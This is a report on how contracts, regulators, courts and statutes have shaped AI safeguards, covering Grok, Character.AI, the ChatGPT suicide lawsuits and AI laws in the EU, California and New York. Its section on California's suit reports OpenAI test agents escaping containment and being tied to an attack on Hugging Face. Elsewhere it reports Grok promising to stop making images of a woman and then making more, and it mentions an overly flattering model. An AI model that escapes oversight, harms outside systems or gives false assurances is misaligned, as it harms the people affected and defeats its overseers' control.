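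Certification gives a buyer limited assurance about specific safeguards. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and reviews risks. Auditors return regularly and can withdraw a certificate, but they don't certify that a particular classifier catches, say, 95% of harmful requests. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, but starting that May, its biological weapons classifiers were missing from its human-feedback platforms for 11 months.

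### A clause that would catch a quiet change

A useful clause has to define weakening in numbers, or a vendor could loosen a threshold without breaching it. It might read:

> The vendor shall give the buyer 30 days' written notice before removing a safeguard listed in this contract, or making a change that lowers the safeguard's catch rate more than two percentage points below the rate at signing. This requirement applies to every route by which the buyer's users reach the model.

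The clause has to compare each version's rate with the rate at signing. If it used the previous version instead, the vendor could cut the rate by one point in each of ten updates, from 95% to 85%, and never give notice. With the fixed baseline, the third cut triggers the duty. A vendor that makes its classifier more accurate, as Anthropic says it did for biology, would owe no notice, so the clause wouldn't discourage repairs. The clause's last sentence covers gaps like the one on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, and products in which another company's software sits between the buyer and the model.

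The buyer also needs a right to test the safeguard, or it will have to trust the vendor's figures. Suppose it sends 500 harmful test prompts through an ordinary account each month and investigates if more than 35 get through. A safeguard that still catches 95% of harmful prompts would fail this test only about 2% of the time, or roughly one false alarm every four years. If the catch rate had slipped to 90%, the safeguard would fail almost 99% of the time. The buyer should keep the prompts secret, since a vendor that knew them could train its classifier to catch those and little else. The vendor must also agree not to ban the account that sends them.

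Vendors have reasonable objections to such a clause. Announcing a weaker safeguard could help attackers, so the notice should be confidential. An urgent fix may lower the catch rate for a few days, so the vendor should be able to report emergency changes afterwards. A vendor with thousands of customers can't let each of them veto an update. A large buyer might get its own version of the model, but most buyers could only hope for a warning and time to leave.

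A buyer that depends on the product, as the Pentagon's commanders depended on Claude, gains little from the right to leave. The contract should therefore require a vendor that weakens a safeguard without notice to restore the earlier version within a few days or pay for the buyer's move to another supplier. The payment matters most for small customers, who can rarely afford to sue over a classifier but could claim a fixed sum by showing two failed tests.

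## Have laws, regulators and courts kept safeguards in place?

Since late 2025, laws and lawsuits have helped change several AI products. X blocked some of Grok's image generation where it was illegal, Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters, and OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the EU. Regulators and courts have been much slower to decide whether anyone broke the law. By early December 2026, the European Commission had not ruled on Grok, and the Raine family's case against OpenAI had not reached a jury.

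### Where Grok's new limits apply

Officials acted within weeks after X let users alter strangers' photos with a loosened version of Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one into xAI on 14 January and two days later demanded that the company stop producing such images. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines banned the chatbot, according to Landers, Cuevas and Craig in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

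In response, X said the Grok account that replies publicly on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. It geoblocked other ways of making such images on X, refusing requests only from users "in jurisdictions where this is illegal", according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). US laws on such images mostly concern nudity and sexual acts, so US users could still make some pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear. The standalone Grok Imagine app continued to make explicit images.

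The geoblock is good evidence that the law changed the product. X had the technology to refuse these requests everywhere and faced criticism everywhere, but it refused them only where a law applied. Publicity may explain why X limited the public account worldwide, since anyone could see its pictures.

X's users had reason not to rely on the company's assurances alone. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on 15 January. She told CBS that Grok had confirmed that she did not consent and had said it would stop, but then made more images of her, some more explicit. A chatbot's statement that it will stop does not prevent further images unless another part of the system enforces it.

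The national bans got the quickest results. All three governments restored access by early February, after X promised safeguards. But a ban also blocks every harmless use of the product, and would be much harder to impose in a country with a large technology industry.

The formal investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom had issued no contravention notices when it answered a *Freedom of Information request* in early 2026, and neither its investigation nor California's seems to have produced a public finding since. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can make a final decision. It also said in February that it could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The Commission has fined X €120 million, but for breaching transparency rules, not over Grok. The US government is now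 supporting Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The EU already had something close to a legally required check before launch. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three published annual reports assessed Grok. A company can therefore pass a review that doesn't cover one of its products, because it can leave that product out of its own assessment. One of X's reports also classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

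This week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. It covers tools made to undress people in images and general image generators sold without reasonable measures to prevent this. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing ones. The objection is strong for Grok inside X, which the Digital Services Act already covered, but weaker for standalone apps, which a law about large platforms may not reach.

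Vergnolle also argues that Grok's safeguards were removed or never built because the priorities were speed, edginess and market value, and cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The suspicion is unproven, but prosecutors can demand internal messages that journalists have not been able to get.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

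Character.AI made a bigger change than X, before any court had found it liable. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company and Google. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* summarises her claim that her 14-year-old son became addicted to the app and died by suicide less than a year after he started using it. Families in other states filed similar suits. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

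On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company also introduced new age checks. The restriction depends on them, because a child who passes as an adult can still use open-ended chat.

Besides the lawsuits, Character.AI faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information from companion makers in September. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots 16 days before the announcement, and two senators had proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors the day before it. Outsiders can't tell which of these pressures mattered most. But the California law did not require the company to end open-ended chat,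 so compliance with it can't fully explain the decision. Fear of further lawsuits is a likely explanation, since a company can't know in advance how much safety will satisfy a jury.

The change also put little of Character.AI's business at risk, since fewer than 10% of its users were under 18, according to the company. Like Bing's turn limit, the change is a crude safeguard. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the judge's early ruling was never tested at trial.

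### What a jury would weigh in the Raine case

Adam Raine's parents are among the plaintiffs in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of lawsuits before one judge. The group began with 13 cases in January, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). It had grown to 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets the families share the documents OpenAI has to hand over, which could show why the company told ChatGPT not to quit conversations about suicide.

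OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he had serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A product can still harm someone who was already ill, but the family must show that ChatGPT contributed to his death, which is harder than showing that it gave dangerous answers.

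The two sides also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service. If the court agrees, the families will probably have to show that the company was careless. A classic formula from a US case of 1947 treats a company as careless for leaving out a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent five deaths on average, each valued at $10 million (invented figures). The expected loss of $50 million exceeds the $20 million burden, so leaving out the safeguard would be careless.

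If ChatGPT is a product, the families have an easier task. Under one test that California courts use, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury can consider how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and how it would have made the product worse. Any latency or false positives that a safeguard added would count in OpenAI's favour. A company that rejected a safeguard for good reasons could therefore win, but it would need evidence about the harm as well as about daily active users.

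A federal court is considering similar questions in a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit continue alongside a related state case because the two were not similar enough to justify halting one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

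The Raine case may already have affected the product. OpenAI announced safety routing a week after the family sued and introduced parental controls within about a month, though it may have planned some of this work earlier. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by what the company had done since the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But OpenAI moved sensitive conversations back to a faster model that October, while the suit was still pending, so a lawsuit doesn't necessarily protect every safeguard a company announces in response.

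### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued fourteen months later, on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is the most direct official accusation that a major AI company let product requirements override safeguards. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proven them.

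The suit concerns models that OpenAI was testing, not a released feature. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its models during training and experiments, and it ran dangerous models in a test environment it knew was flawed. Leaving safeguards off can be legitimate in a test, but the developer must then contain the model in some other way, so the case depends mainly on how OpenAI isolated and monitored the models.

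Some of the state's allegations are specific enough to check. It alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI made that admission, it is much better evidence than the state's description of the company's culture. It would show that containment failed often, but not that anyone decided to accept the failures in order to move faster.

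*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state disputes that last claim, saying OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

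Pusateri is right that other companies have the same problem. In the same month, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI over it. That does not excuse weak containment at OpenAI, but the company deserves credit for pausing training and tightening its controls before California sued. The suit can't have caused those changes, though the state's earlier inquiries might have contributed.

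### What the statutes require

California brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which existed long before chatbots. Newer statutes deal with AI directly. Some require a safeguard, some require disclosure, and some penalise a company for breaking its own promises.

| Law | Applies from | Requires a safeguard? | Requires disclosure? | Penalises a broken promise? |
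|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Yes, including risk management and human oversight | Yes, to business users and regulators | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, though the company largely chooses which | Mostly to regulators | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, output marking | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems | Yes, a mark that software can detect | The mark is itself a disclosure | No |
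| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Yes, on self-harm and on sexual content for minors | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No particular one | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No particular one | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses come closest to regulating the trade-off between product requirements and safeguards. A provider has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. But these rules cover listed uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and most ordinary chatbot conversations fall outside them. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them by at least 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready and partly because of compliance costs.

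A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These requirements could support a case against a company that skipped its tests to meet a launch date, though the Commission gained the power to impose fines only four months ago.

The output-marking duty has had the clearest effect on products. OpenAI announced its long-delayed text watermark two months after the duty began. The Act requires marking to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and allows for the cost of implementation. A watermark that weakens when someone edits the text may therefore still comply. OpenAI's default marking, like X's geoblock, applies only in some jurisdictions.

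SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish details of it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

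These requirements are mostly light. False positives do little damage, since a crisis message shown by mistake to a novelist interrupts the work for only a few seconds. But the law sets no minimum success rate, and GPT-4o was trained for such situations and still failed in long conversations. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made. That figure would be more useful alongside an estimate of how many users needed a referral but didn't get one.

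SB 53 deals with much larger disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Each company writes most of its framework's content, so the law mainly enforces commitments the company chose. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

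The law also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections would help employees like the OpenAI testers who had to rush GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk checks in 2024. They probably wouldn't have helped the colleagues who found HH's flattery excessive in 2025, since flattery doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The retaliation ban also excludes contractors and most product staff, though other employment laws may cover them.

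The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amended law omits the ban. It will require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

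### Do companies promise less when promises are binding?

A law that penalises broken promises may lead companies to make fewer of them. A cautious company will make a promise only when

value of the trust gained > chance of breaking the promise × penalty

A higher penalty for breaking a promise gives a company a reason to keep it, but also a reason to replace it with something vaguer. The company could swap an easily broken pledge to catch 95% of harmful requests for a pledge to use "appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to break.

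Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the objection, but the evidence that the law influenced the decision is weak. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and a pause would have cost it far more than any single fine under the law. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, each week of delay would cost about $19 million in revenue, or 19 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Unless the state could prove many violations, the fine gives a company little reason either to keep an expensive promise or to avoid making one.

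Lawsuits over misleading statements are a bigger threat. In their October suits, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of the company's computing to safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. Florida, which sued in June, accuses OpenAI of concealing risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A company that had promised less would have given the states less to cite, but it could still be accused of hiding what it knew.

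A company's honest warnings can also be used against it. The four non-profits' case, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, relies heavily on AI executives' statements about the dangers of their own products. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers who read this complaint might advise their clients to say less about risk, and perhaps to measure less of it. Mandatory disclosure limits how far companies can protect themselves by staying silent, because a company selling shares to the public has to disclose material risks. Anthropic could not easily have left out its warning to investors.

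If the law itself requires a safeguard, a company can't escape the duty by promising less, so supporters of mandatory minimums have a good reply to the objection. OpenAI's conduct supports their argument, since the company held back its watermark until a law required one. SB 53 applies a weaker version of the idea. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers certain subjects, but they can still promise little on each one.

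But legal minimums create new ways to avoid a safeguard. SB 243's extra duties apply when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Another California law, AB 1043, should make ignorance harder to claim. From January 2027, it requires operating systems and app stores to share a user's age range with apps that request it, and it treats developers who receive the age range as knowing it.
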